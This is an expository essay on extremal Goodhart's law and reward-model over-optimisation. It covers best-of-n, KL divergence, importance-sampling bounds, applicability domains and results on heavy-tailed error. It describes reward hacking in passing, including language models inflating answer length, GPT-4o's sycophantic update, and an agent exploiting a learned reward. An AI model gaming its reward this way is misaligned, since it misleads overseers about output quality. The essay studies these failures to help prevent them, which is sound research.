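# Extremal Goodhart: does more data fix it, or only move the place where the proxy fails?

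## Extremal Goodhart and the two ways of adding data

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop working once someone starts aiming at it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. Extremal Goodhart is the version of the law in which a score agrees well with what its designer wants on ordinary cases but disagrees badly on the cases where the score is highest. Those cases are usually rare, so the designer has little or no data on them. Adding data is the obvious remedy, but it is unclear whether this fixes the failure or only moves it to other cases.

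Suppose a tomato grower wants the heaviest possible crop. Testing a dose of fertiliser takes a whole season, so the grower relies on the neighbours' records. The neighbours gave each plant between 0 and 20 grams of fertiliser, and a straight line fits their yields very well over that range. It predicts about 2 kilograms of tomatoes for an unfed plant, plus 90 grams for every gram of fertiliser. Because the line keeps rising, the dose with the highest predicted yield is the largest one available. If that is 200 grams, the predicted crop is 20 kilograms.

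In this example, the crop's weight is the *true value*, which is what the designer wants but must pay to measure, one *label* at a time. The fitted line is the *proxy*, the learned score that stands in for the true value. The grower picking a dose is the *optimiser*, which can be any process that searches for high proxy scores, including an algorithm that trains a large neural network.

Suppose that the real yield at a dose of x grams is 2 + 0.1x − 0.0005x² kilograms. Between 0 and 20 grams, the line stays within about 35 grams of that curve, and ordinary variation between plants would hide the difference. At 200 grams, the line predicts 20 kilograms, but the plant yields 2, the same as with no fertiliser. The best dose is 100 grams, which yields 7 kilograms.

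### Four Goodhart effects

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is the true value plus noise, so selecting high scores partly selects for high noise. In extremal Goodhart, selecting for the proxy leads into a region where the relation between proxy and true value no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, an intervention on the system breaks the relation, as when a builder trusts a wind model and puts up so many windmills that they change the wind. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with its own goals exploits the proxy.

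Regressional and extremal Goodhart are easy to confuse, since in both the top-scoring option is worse than its score suggests. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out the regressional case for a normally distributed true value X and independent, normally distributed noise Z. Each extra point of proxy score adds Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)) points of true value on average, or half a point when the variances are equal. Selecting for a higher score therefore still increases the expected true value, and the top-scoring option remains the best choice. Under extremal Goodhart, the true value can fall while the proxy keeps rising, as it does for the tomatoes beyond 100 grams.

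An online critique, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, argues that regressional Goodhart does not deserve the name, because the proxy was an imperfect measure before anyone optimised it and is no worse at the top of the range. That seems right as a reading of Goodhart's original remark, which was about regularities that collapse. Manheim and Garrabrant keep the category anyway, as the one effect that is unavoidable with any inexact measure.

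They trace extremal Goodhart to two sources. One is *model insufficiency*, a model too simple for the extremes. They write the proxy as M = G + G′, where G is the goal and G′ is an error that varies with the state of the world. G′ is small in the region used to fit the model, but selecting for high M moves away from that region. Their machine-learning example generalises the grower's mistake. Somebody fits a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms are tiny in the observed range, and the optimiser then moves to where those terms are large.

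The other source is a *change in regime*. The goal equals M + x up to some threshold a, and M + y above it. The model may be exactly right about everything observed so far and still fail. One of their examples is an instrument that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. Another is the relation between height and wind speed, which changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere.

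More data would help much more with an insufficient model than with a change that happens only outside the observed range. An insufficient model is already slightly wrong within that range. The tomato curve bends a little even between 0 and 20 grams, so a grower with enough records and a model that can fit the bend could in principle find the peak at 100 grams without ever giving a plant more than 20. But if every plant dies above 60 grams, records from below 20 grams contain no sign of it, no matter how many there are.

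The scope of the term was in dispute from the start. Garrabrant first illustrated extremal Goodhart with the taste for sugar, which served people well when sugar was scarce but harms them now that it is plentiful. One reader objected that this was merely extrapolation beyond the data, and wanted to reserve Goodhart's name for cases where the proxy and the true value diverge while one of them stays in its familiar range, as when artificial sweeteners supply sweetness without calories. Garrabrant agreed that a mismatch between training data and later conditions is not always a Goodhart effect, but said it is one when the conditions are new because the proxy is high, and the proxy is high because somebody optimised it.

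By that test, a diagnostic model that fails after a hospital buys a new scanner is a case of ordinary change in the inputs, while a drug-design model that fails on the molecules it ranks first is a case of extremal Goodhart. Garrabrant's usage is more helpful for a question about data because it links where the failure occurs to the proxy. The new scanner stays the same while engineers collect labels for it. In extremal Goodhart, however, the proxy's errors partly determine which inputs the optimiser selects, so refitting the proxy can also change which inputs it selects.

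### Reward models, best-of-n and KL divergence

For language models, the true value is often people's judgement of an answer. Collecting those judgements is slow and expensive, so developers train a *reward model*. They show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which answer each person prefers, and fit a model that gives higher scores to answers people would choose. That score is the proxy. Gao and colleagues describe how it could fail at the extremes. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may have learned that longer is always better, and an optimiser will then make answers longer than is helpful. In other experiments, they saw trained models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a recent survey, gives the same explanation for current systems, that strong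 optimisation pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data.

In *Lecture 9* of a course on this kind of training, Lambert instead treats over-optimisation as a problem of measurement rather than generalisation, because the proxy score improves even on held-out data while users' satisfaction does not follow it. The two accounts are compatible because they concern different models. The language model generalises well at earning high scores, but the reward model generalises badly to the answers it now has to score. More labels can repair the reward model's poor generalisation, but they don't help if the labels themselves reward the wrong thing.

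In April 2025 OpenAI shipped an update that made GPT-4o validate nearly anything users told it, and withdrew it three days later. Lambert reports that the training used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that people who tried the new version in comparison tests preferred it. People labeling the flattering answers might well have approved of them. So this much-cited case is a doubtful example of extremal Goodhart, and more data of the same kind might have changed little.

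The simplest optimiser, *best-of-n*, draws n answers from the language model, scores each with the reward model and keeps the top one. A larger n means harder optimisation. Reinforcement learning, the main alternative, adjusts the language model itself to produce higher-scoring answers. For both, researchers track the *KL divergence*, which measures how far optimisation has moved the distribution of answers from the starting one. It is the average, over answers drawn after optimisation, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability after optimisation and its probability before. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

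OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart’s law* includes a handy special case. If the optimiser merely throws away everything outside some set of answers, the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of the set's original probability. Ten nats then means a set that the starting model hits about once in 22,000 tries. For best-of-n the usual formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula follows from ranks. Each answer has a percentile u under the proxy, between 0 and 1, and for the starting model all percentiles are equally likely. The highest of n draws falls below u with probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over that density gives the formula. The result grows slowly with n, from 0.6 nats at n = 4 to 3.2 at n = 64, 5.9 at n = 1,000, and 10 at around n = 60,000.

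Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. If a model has only two possible answers, equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to the true divergence when each answer is so improbable that n draws rarely contain a repeat, which is usually the case with long texts and moderate n.

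Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers commonly subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the score during reinforcement learning, to stop the model from drifting too far from where it began. But KL divergence is a rough measure of optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning requires a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect, and they advise against using it to compare the two methods.

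### Passive data and the labelling loop

A designer who distrusts a proxy can add data in two ways. *Passive data*, such as more neighbours' records or more rated answers from the starting model, come from a source that doesn't depend on what the optimiser chooses. In a *labelling loop*, the designer optimises the proxy, gets labels for whatever the optimiser picked, refits the proxy and repeats.

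Adding data from outside the usual range can be far more informative than adding more from within it. Suppose that the yields of identical tomato plants have a standard deviation of about half a kilogram, and that the grower now fits a curve with a squared term. A thousand records from the 0–20 gram range cannot establish that the curve bends, because the standard error of the bend is as large as the bend itself. Reducing that error to a tenth of the bend takes more than 100,000 such records. Adding a single plant fed 200 grams to the original thousand records reduces it to about 4 per cent of the bend.

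The same point applies to language models, where KL divergence measures how far optimisation has moved the model from its starting point. Suppose optimisation simply restricts the model to a certain set of answers, and this gives a KL divergence of 10 nats. Passive sampling from the starting model then needs about 22,000 labels, on average, for each one that lands in the set. A labelling loop samples from the optimised model instead, so every label lands in the set.

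*Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to design proteins, materials and other things from a fixed dataset. It describes this as a zero-round version of active learning, the practice of choosing which inputs to label next. A designer who can't get more labels should often avoid inputs on which the model is unsure, while one who can has reason to seek those inputs out.

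*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) provides early evidence that the choice matters for human feedback. The team trained agents on tasks that included Atari games, using a reward model fitted to human feedback. In one variant, they gathered all the feedback at the beginning of training, and the agent later reached situations that this feedback had not covered. On Pong, an electronic form of table tennis, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. The team concluded that feedback generally has to be gathered as training proceeds. But the comparison puts passive data at a disadvantage, because an agent at the start of training plays very differently from a skilled one. Passive data from competent players might have done much better.

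The loop can take more than one round. A single plant at 200 grams was enough earlier because the grower's new model had the right shape. In the case where every plant dies above 60 grams, the first trial plant, at 200 grams, dies. The grower refits the curve, which now peaks at about 90 grams, and a second plant dies there the following year. Each of these labels takes one plant and one season. If the grower had put the whole field on 200 grams in the first year, they would have learned no more and lost the crop.

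## What the edge of a dataset is

The claim that optimisation will find the edge of a dataset needs a definition of the edge. Engineers, chemists and statisticians have defined it in four main ways: by the range of each variable, by the convex hull of the data points, by how well the data cover a region, and by whether the data determine the value of an input. The same input can be inside the edge under one definition and outside it under another.

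### The range of each variable

The simplest way to define the edge of a dataset is by its smallest and largest values. The tomato grower's records cover doses from 0 to 20 grams, so the upper edge is 20 grams. With several variables, the ranges form a box. Chemists use such boxes for models that predict a property of a molecule from its structure, because the OECD's 2004 principles for these models require a stated domain of applicability.

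Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*, point out that a box doesn't account for empty regions or correlations between variables. If the neighbours who fed their plants more also watered them more, the box contains a plant with 20 grams of fertiliser and hardly any water, although nobody has grown one.

Optimisers do end up in such corners. Yang, Balaprakash and Leyffer (2021), in *Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates*, trained a network to predict an engine's torque and exhaust gases from its fuel injection, speed and compression ratio. They then searched for the cleanest way to make a 25-minute drive. When they limited each variable only to its own range, the network predicted negative emissions for the best solution. That solution was inside the box formed by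 the ranges, but outside the thin sliver of it that the training data filled.

### The convex hull

Yang and colleagues fixed the problem by confining the search to the *convex hull* of the data, which is the set of all weighted averages of the data points. In two dimensions, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Many researchers call a prediction inside the hull interpolation and one outside it extrapolation.

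The hull can still contain large gaps. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024) observe in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* that if all the data lie on a circle, the hull includes the empty middle. In *Obey validity limits of data-driven models*, Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2020) tested what an optimiser does with such gaps. They sampled a known function of two variables in eight differently shaped regions, trained a small neural network on each sample and searched for the input with the lowest prediction. On a banana-shaped sample, the optimiser limited to the hull chose a point outside the banana, where the network predicted −5.2 and was wrong by 8.5. With a boundary that followed the shape of the data, the error at the chosen point was 0.1. On a sample with two separate clusters, the error was 3.7 with the hull and 0.01 with the boundary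 that followed the data. In three of the eight cases, the choice of boundary made almost no difference.

Gaps like these also occur in real data. The same team examined records with 20 input variables from a sulphur recovery plant and found several holes and a separate cluster. So a dataset can have edges in its interior as well as around the outside.

In high dimensions, the hull has the opposite fault and leaves out nearly every new point. Suppose the data have 100 independent variables, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A new point then lies about 10 units from the centre, because its 100 squared deviations add up to about 100. Along the line from the centre to that point, the data points also have a standard deviation of 1, so the furthest of a million reaches only about 5 units. No average of them can reach 10, so the new point is outside the hull. It would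 take about 10²³ data points for even one to be likely to reach that far.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, found the same pattern in real images. They described each image by features from a trained image-recognition network and counted how many of 100,000 test images fell inside the hull of a million training images. The share was 90 per cent with 10 of the network's 512 features, 26 per cent with 20, and 1 per cent with 30. Since such networks classify new images well, the team concluded that position relative to the hull is a poor predictor of how well a model will do.

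Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, argued that earlier work had counted too many dimensions. In simple image classifiers, the activity of the 128 units in the last hidden layer could be compressed to 4 or 8 numbers with almost no loss of accuracy, and in that smaller space nearly all test images lay inside the hull of the training data. But this does not hold for all models. Zeni, Anelli and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials*, studied models that predict the energies of groups of atoms and the forces on them. These models reached their best accuracy only with so many dimensions that most test points lay outside the hull.

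Both replies nevertheless suggest replacing hull membership with a measure of how close a test point is to the training data. Bonnasse-Gahot found that distance from the training data predicted mistakes better than hull membership did, and Zeni and colleagues found that errors rose as the training data around a test point grew sparser. But the test points in these studies mostly came from the same kind of source as the training data, and no optimiser had picked them. Being outside the hull is too common to serve as a warning, but that does not make it safe for an optimiser to go there.

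### Density and coverage

A density-based edge encloses the regions where data are plentiful. One common method places a small bump on every data point and adds up the bumps, so the total is high where points are close together and low where they are sparse. Schultz and colleagues tested this on several materials datasets. Where the density was low, the models' predictions and uncertainty estimates were generally worse.

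Checking the density of the training data can also show that cases people consider new are not. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024) reports over 700 tests on materials whose chemistry or crystal symmetry was missing from the training data. The models did well on most of them because most of these materials lay in regions that the training data covered well. They failed mainly on materials outside those regions, where a larger training set helped little or even made performance worse.

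Restricting an optimiser to regions where the data is dense has a mixed record. In *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, Zhu and Burer (2024) ran 37,800 experiments on seven test functions, restricting the optimiser with a box, a convex hull or an isolation forest, a method that excludes points which are easy to separate from the rest. They measured the model's error at the point the optimiser chose. The median error with the isolation forest was between 16 and 147 per cent of the box's, depending on the function and how they sampled it, and with the hull it was between 42 and 103 per cent.

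The paper's own method won 13 of the 14 comparisons. It draws the hull around inputs and outcomes together, so the predicted outcome must also be a weighted average of recorded ones. This prevents absurd predictions, but it also means the optimiser can never predict anything better than the best result on record, which would limit a grower who wants a heavier crop than any neighbour has had.

Density also ignores which inputs the optimiser chooses, and a gap in the data does no harm if the optimiser never chooses inputs from it. *Coverage* accounts for this by dividing each input's probability under the optimiser's distribution by its probability under the distribution that supplied the data. A ratio of 1,000 means that the optimiser chooses the input a thousand times as often as the data source supplied it. The ratio is infinite if the optimiser chooses an input that the source never supplies.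 The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the optimiser's choices.

### How many old samples a new distribution needs

Suppose a developer has paid for ratings of ordinary answers from a language model, and wants to use them to estimate the average rating of the answers that best-of-1,000 would select. *Importance sampling* does this by giving more weight to the ordinary answers that best-of-1,000 would favour:

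estimate = (1/N) × the sum of f(x) · ρ(x) over the N old samples.

Here f(x) is the label of sample x, and ρ(x) is its coverage ratio. The estimate is right on average, but if only a few samples have large ratios, it depends almost entirely on whether those few are drawn.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, proved that the number of samples needed is roughly exp(KL). Write L for the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one. With exp(L + t) samples, the expected error is at most

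‖f‖ · ( e^(−t/4) + 2 √P(log ρ > L + t/2) ),

where ‖f‖ is the root-mean-square size of f and P is a probability, both under the new distribution. With only exp(L − t) samples, the method fails even when f equals 1 everywhere. The chance that the estimate reaches 1 − δ is then at most

e^(−t/2) + P(log ρ ≤ L − t/2) / (1 − δ).

Both bounds are useful when log ρ usually stays close to its average, L. The sample size then has a fairly sharp threshold on a logarithmic scale.

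*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) gives a reason for the lower limit. The most extreme way to reweight N samples is to put all the weight on one of them, and its KL divergence from equal weights is log N. So N old samples cannot represent a shift of much more than log N nats.

| Shift | KL divergence | Old samples needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-1,000 | 5.9 nats | 370 |
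| Best-of-60,000 | 10 nats | 22,000 |
| A larger shift | 50 nats | 5 × 10²¹ |

For best-of-n, exp(KL) is about n/2.7, which gives 370 samples for best-of-1,000. That is plausible, because the winner of 1,000 draws usually comes from about the top thousandth of ordinary answers, and such answers begin to turn up in a sample of a few hundred. But at this sample size estimation is only starting to become possible, and good accuracy takes many more samples. With f equal to 1 everywhere, 370 samples leave a standard error of more than 100 per cent for best-of-1,000. Reducing it to 10 per cent takes about 50,000 samples, or about 3 million for best-of-60,000. Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, found a similar relationship when simulating rare events. As the events became rarer, the number of samples needed grew at the same rate whether they derived it from the KL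 divergence or from the standard error, but the constants differed.

Reinforcement learning can move a language model much further than best-of-n does. At 50 nats, about 5 × 10²¹ old samples would be needed, and collecting them at a billion labels a second would take about 160,000 years. For long texts, log ρ may vary by several nats between texts, and a difference of 7 nats would change the requirement by a factor of about a thousand. Even a thousandth of the requirement is far more labels than anyone could collect.

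These numbers apply to a designer who never uses a label on one input to predict the value of another. That restriction is severe. For example, if f equals 1 everywhere, a designer who can assume that f is constant needs only one label to learn its average, but importance sampling still needs about exp(KL) labels.

Generalisation can therefore make a large KL divergence harmless. Suppose a language model begins one answer in a thousand with “Certainly”, and optimisation makes it begin every answer that way without changing anything else. The KL divergence is 6.9 nats, which is more than best-of-1,000 sampling produces. The old labels are still as useful if the word doesn't affect quality and the reward model has learned to give it no weight.

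Generalisation makes an even larger difference in the tomato example. The neighbours never used 200 grams of fertiliser, so the KL divergence is infinite and no number of their records would be enough for importance sampling. But a grower who correctly assumes a curve with a squared term can still learn its shape from enough of those records.

### What the data leave undetermined

The remaining definition makes such assumptions explicit. Choose a class of models and a tolerance. An input lies beyond the edge if two models in the class fit the data about equally well but disagree about that input by more than the tolerance. (The eluder dimension, a quantity from the theory of bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses an option and sees only that option's result, limits how often a learner can run into such disagreements.)

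Under this definition, the same data can have very different edges. Take a thousand records spread evenly between 0 and 20 grams, with yields that vary by half a kilogram from plant to plant. The standard error of a prediction then depends heavily on which curves the grower allows:

| Curves allowed | Standard error at 200 grams | Dose at which it reaches half a kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 0.5 kg | 190 grams |
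| Lines plus a squared term | 19 kg | 40 grams |
| Squared and cubed terms | 700 kg | 28 grams |

A theorem in *Function Extrapolation with Neural Networks and Its Application for Manifolds* (2024) gives a general form of the same dependence. The error outside the data is at most the error inside the data multiplied by a condition number, which depends on the functions the model combines. Adding functions can increase that number.

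This definition fails when the class doesn't include the true function. The straight line has a standard error of half a kilogram at 200 grams, but its prediction is 18 kilograms too high. All straight lines that fit the records agree fairly well at that dose, and all of them are wrong. This can happen even at a labelled input. In an example from Zhu and Burer, the true function is (x − 1.75)², and a straight line fitted to four exact measurements has its lowest value within their range at x = 1. The line predicts 0.09 there, although the measurement at that point was 0.56. Checking the fit would reveal the problem in that example, but variation between plants hides it from the grower.

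One protection is to be stricter than the class requires. For a linear model, chemists compute the *leverage* of an input x,

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x,

where the rows of X are the training inputs. The standard error of the prediction is √h times the noise in a single measurement. A common rule is to distrust any input whose leverage is more than three times the average over the training data. For the grower's straight line, that puts the edge at about 23 grams instead of 190. *Development of a QSAR model for predicting PPARα activation by PFAS*, which models how a group of persistent industrial chemicals acts on a human receptor, combines this rule with the box.

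Another protection is to widen the class. If the grower allows for a sudden change at any dose, the data settle nothing above 20 grams or in a wide gap between two recorded doses. The edge then lies close to the data, much as it does under the density definition. Schweidtmann and colleagues likewise write that a model is valid only where the data are dense, “unless strong assumptions” hold about the function. Without such assumptions, even a huge dataset leaves some things open. If every neighbour used the same soil, their records contain no information about how tomatoes would grow in another. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) proposes the word “hyperpolation” for predictions in a direction along which the data do not vary.

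Neural networks partly learn the relevant directions. *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (2023) defines interpolation by the convex hull of a network's learned features, so two networks trained on the same data can place the edge differently. Density also depends on the representation. Zeni and colleagues found that their density measure changed with how they represented the atoms. The measure also tended to be low where models trained on different parts of the data disagreed, which suggests that coverage can often stand in for a direct test of what the data don't determine.

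The definition based on what the data leave undetermined is the most useful for deciding whether more data will help. Under it, gaps in the data count as part of the edge, high-dimensional inputs are not nearly all out of range, and a label in one place can determine values elsewhere. But its reliability depends on the class of models, and nobody knows a small class that is sure to contain people's judgements of text. For reward models, poor coverage and disagreement between models are therefore practical warning signs, but neither is conclusive. Several reward models can agree on the score of an answer far from their data and all be wrong, as the grower's straight lines are at 200 grams.

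## The argument that optimisation always finds the edge

If every finite dataset has an edge, it seems a short step to the claim that a strong enough optimiser will defeat any proxy learned from finite data. Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. Finite data leave the true value of some inputs undetermined.
2. The proxy overrates some of these inputs.
3. A strong enough optimiser reaches them.
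4. They score higher than the inputs that are truly good.
5. More data leave the same situation further out.

The first four premises concern a single dataset, and they describe the tomato grower's choice of 200 grams well. Only the last premise extends the argument from this one mistake to all datasets.

### Undetermined and overrated inputs

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) starts from the general point that a finite training sample specifies the learning objective on only part of the input space. A good assumption could cover the rest, as the curve with a squared term does for the grower. Records from below 20 grams cannot confirm that assumption at higher doses, so there the grower relies on the assumption rather than the data.

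An undetermined value does no harm if the proxy's estimate is too low, because the optimiser then does not select that input. But proxies usually err in both directions, and picking the highest score favours overestimates. Suppose 10,000 inputs all have the same true value, and the proxy's errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is right on average, but the top score is too high by about 3.9, or by about 4.9 with a million inputs.

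This selection for error disappears if the designer can score candidates by their true value. In an experiment in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), best-of-n selection kept improving when the verifier checked candidates by executing them, and reached a true value of 0.83. With a learned verifier, the true value peaked near n = 512 and fell to 0.10 at n = 2,048, while the learned score kept rising. So the premise fails wherever checking is quick and exact, as in some programming tasks. But a tomato plant takes a season to grow, and there is no exact test of whether readers will like an essay.

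### How far a search goes

Best-of-n is a weaker explorer than it looks. Suppose that a designer has N labelled examples, and that the search draws n new candidates from the same source. Score all N + n of them with one fixed rule, and ignore ties. Nothing about the scores distinguishes a labelled draw from a new one, so each of the N + n is equally likely to come top. Since n of them are searched candidates,

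P(the top scorer is a searched candidate) = n / (N + n).

With a million labelled examples and 10,000 candidates, the probability that the best candidate scores higher than every labelled example is 10,000 / 1,010,000, or about 1 per cent. With a million candidates, it is one half.

By the same symmetry, any one labelled example outscores all n candidates with probability 1/(n + 1), so on average N/(n + 1) of the N labelled examples outscore the winner. With a million labelled examples and 10,000 candidates, that is about 100 examples. For evidence about the winner, the designer can check whether the labels of those examples are as good as their scores. This is consistent with the exp(KL) theorem on importance sampling, which implies that best-of-10,000 needs at least roughly 3,700 old samples.

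The result holds only if the score does not depend on the labelled examples, but a proxy is fitted to them. Fitting corrects the proxy where it overrates a labelled example, but not where it overrates a new candidate. The most overrated input is therefore more likely to be a candidate found by search than the formula suggests. A designer can restore the symmetry between labelled examples and candidates by keeping some labelled examples out of the fit. With 100,000 held-out examples and 10,000 candidates, the most overrated input is a candidate 9 per cent of the time.

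The number of labels per prompt also matters. If a million labelled answers cover 100,000 different prompts, each prompt has only ten. A search through 10,000 answers to one prompt will find one that beats all ten labelled answers 99.9 per cent of the time. The other 999,990 labels help only as far as the proxy generalises correctly from one prompt to another.

The bound does not apply to an optimiser that changes the distribution it draws from. Suppose a training method draws 1,000 answers in each round, keeps the best tenth, and adjusts the language model to produce only answers of that standard. After 20 perfect rounds, it has drawn only 20,000 answers, but the model's typical answer now belongs to a set that the starting model would hit once in 10²⁰ tries. A million labelled examples from the starting model would almost certainly include none from that set. The method gets this far because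 each round draws from the model as adjusted by the previous round. Reinforcement learning works in a similar way, though less tidily.

Searches that follow the proxy's gradients can go further still. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used one to find text that scored highly on Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The best string had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the language model Llama 2-chat, so ordinary sampling would need around 10⁵⁸² draws to produce it, far more than any dataset could hold. But it scored 2.2, against an average of 0.3 for the language model's usual output, which the team considered a small gain.

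### When error beats value

Overrated inputs do damage only if they outscore the good ones. The proxy score U is the true value V plus an error X, so U = V + X. Kwa and colleagues modelled optimisation as keeping only the options whose score exceeds a threshold t, and asked what happens to the average V as t rises. When X and V are independent, the answer depends on their *tails*, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare.

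If the true value V and the error X are both normal with standard deviation 1, a score of 10 is about 70 billion times as likely to come from a value of 5 and an error of 5 as from a value of 0 and an error of 10. This is because, under a normal distribution, one large deviation is far less likely than two moderate ones. High scorers therefore have a good deal of true value.

If the error has a heavy tail, with a probability density that falls as the fourth power of its size, an error of 10 is only 16 times rarer than an error of 5. A value of 5 is still about 270,000 times rarer than a value of 0, so an option that scores 10 most likely has an ordinary value and an enormous error.

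Kwa and colleagues proved general versions of both cases. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the average V of the selected options grows without limit. If the error's tail is heavier than any exponential (with a regularity condition) and V's tail is lighter by somewhat more than a factor of t, the average V returns to its level before selection. They call this second outcome catastrophic Goodhart, which is a little strong, since selection only fails to raise the average. Independent error can't push the average below its starting point, because an option with a higher V needs a smaller error to pass the threshold.

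El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, examined cases between these extremes. When the true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponentially distributed, the average true value rises with selection and then levels off, so further selection neither helps nor harms. With a power-law error, the average rises, then drops sharply and ends at its starting value.

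They also estimated how selective a designer can safely be when errors have thick tails. The fraction kept should not be much smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between proxy and true value before selection. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14 per cent. Keeping only the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors are normal instead, their formula puts the limit for a correlation of 0.99 at about the top one in 50 billion. A thick tail in the true value also allows stricter selection. In one example where both the true value and the errors had power-law tails, harm set in only at about the top one in four million.

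All of these results assume that the error is independent of the true value, and that assumption fails in extremal Goodhart. The grower's error is tiny at 20 grams and huge at 200, where the yield is poor. If the neighbours' doses were spread evenly, their plants averaged about 2.9 kilograms. The plant at 200 grams yields 2 kilograms, and independent error could not have produced a result below the average.

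Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption. For a true value and an error that are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, they showed that the average true value above a high threshold m is about

m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

If the true value varies more than the error does (a > b), this always increases with m, since c cannot be below −√(ab). Light-tailed error is then harmless even when it depends on the true value. If instead a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the error varies more than the true value and tends to be high where the true value is low. The same formula then gives −m/4, so each extra point of proxy score lowers the expected true value by a quarter of a point.

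Light tails guarantee even less when V and the error are not jointly normal. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is normal with standard deviation 1. The error has standard deviation 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. This proxy is perfect for the best options, yet the average V of the selected options stays below 1 however strict the selection. An excellent option has no error to lift its score, so it passes a high threshold only if its V is that high, and far more mediocre options pass because of large positive errors. If the error had the same spread everywhere, the average V would grow without limit as selection became stricter. So making a proxy more accurate on the best inputs can make optimisation worse if the proxy stays inaccurate on mediocre ones.

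When a heavy-tailed error depends on the true value, strict selection on the proxy can drive the true value down as far as it can go. Majka and El-Mhamdi built an example in which large errors accompany low true values, and strict selection drives the true value to its minimum. In another example, by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the error averages zero and has the same small variance at every level of the true value, but its tail is slightly thicker where the true value is lower. As selection gets stricter, the average true value falls without limit. In ordinary data, such an error can look equally small everywhere, because the data contain so little of the tail.

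Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies to two open reward models by scoring 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 strings written by a language model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, although one was ambiguous. That suggests light-tailed errors, but samples of this size give little evidence about strings far rarer than one in 30,000. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had also seen the true value fall under optimisation, which would not happen if the error were light-tailed and independent of the value. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and value are dependent, so that whatever earns undeserved points also makes the answers worse.

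Optimisation does not always find inputs where the proxy fails, though. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) created thousands of small artificial environments, such as grids and trees, each with a true reward. They made proxies by mixing the true reward with a second, random one in different proportions, and then optimised each proxy increasingly hard. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. These proxies were not learned from data, so the percentage is weak evidence about reward models, but the experiments show that an imperfect proxy can be fully optimised without this drop in true reward.

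### Limiting the optimiser

If strong optimisation causes the failure, a designer can use less of it. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) proved a supporting result they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information a designer can convey about the true value, some proxy within that limit beats no optimisation, provided that the optimiser is weak enough and a mild condition holds. The theorem does not specify how weak the optimiser must be. There are three kinds of limit that could be used to set its strength, and each involves a trade-off.

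Taylor (2016) proposed the *quantiliser*, which uses the proxy to rank options from an ordinary source and picks at random from the top fraction q. This makes no option more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the source. If the source produces a ruinous option once in a million tries, a quantiliser with q = 1/1,000 produces one at most once in a thousand, however wrong the proxy is. Best-of-n has the same protection, with n in place of 1/q.

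The drawback is that a quantiliser rarely finds answers that its source almost never produces. If one answer in a billion is brilliant, this quantiliser gives a brilliant one at most once in a million tries. The protection also depends on how often the source does harm. If it does harm once in a hundred tries, a factor of 1,000 gives no protection, because the upper limit on the chance of harm is then above 100%.

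Limiting the KL divergence protects less. Suppose the proxy score has a heavy tail, with a 1/t³ chance of exceeding t. An optimised model that gives one answer in 1,000 a score above 10,000 raises its average score by about 10 or more. Those answers have become a billion times as likely as before, but the KL divergence is only about 0.02 nats, because it is an average over all answers and the other 999 in every 1,000 have barely changed. Kwa and colleagues proved that for any heavy-tailed proxy, optimisation can raise the average score by any amount while keeping the KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. The average true value may then be no better than before.

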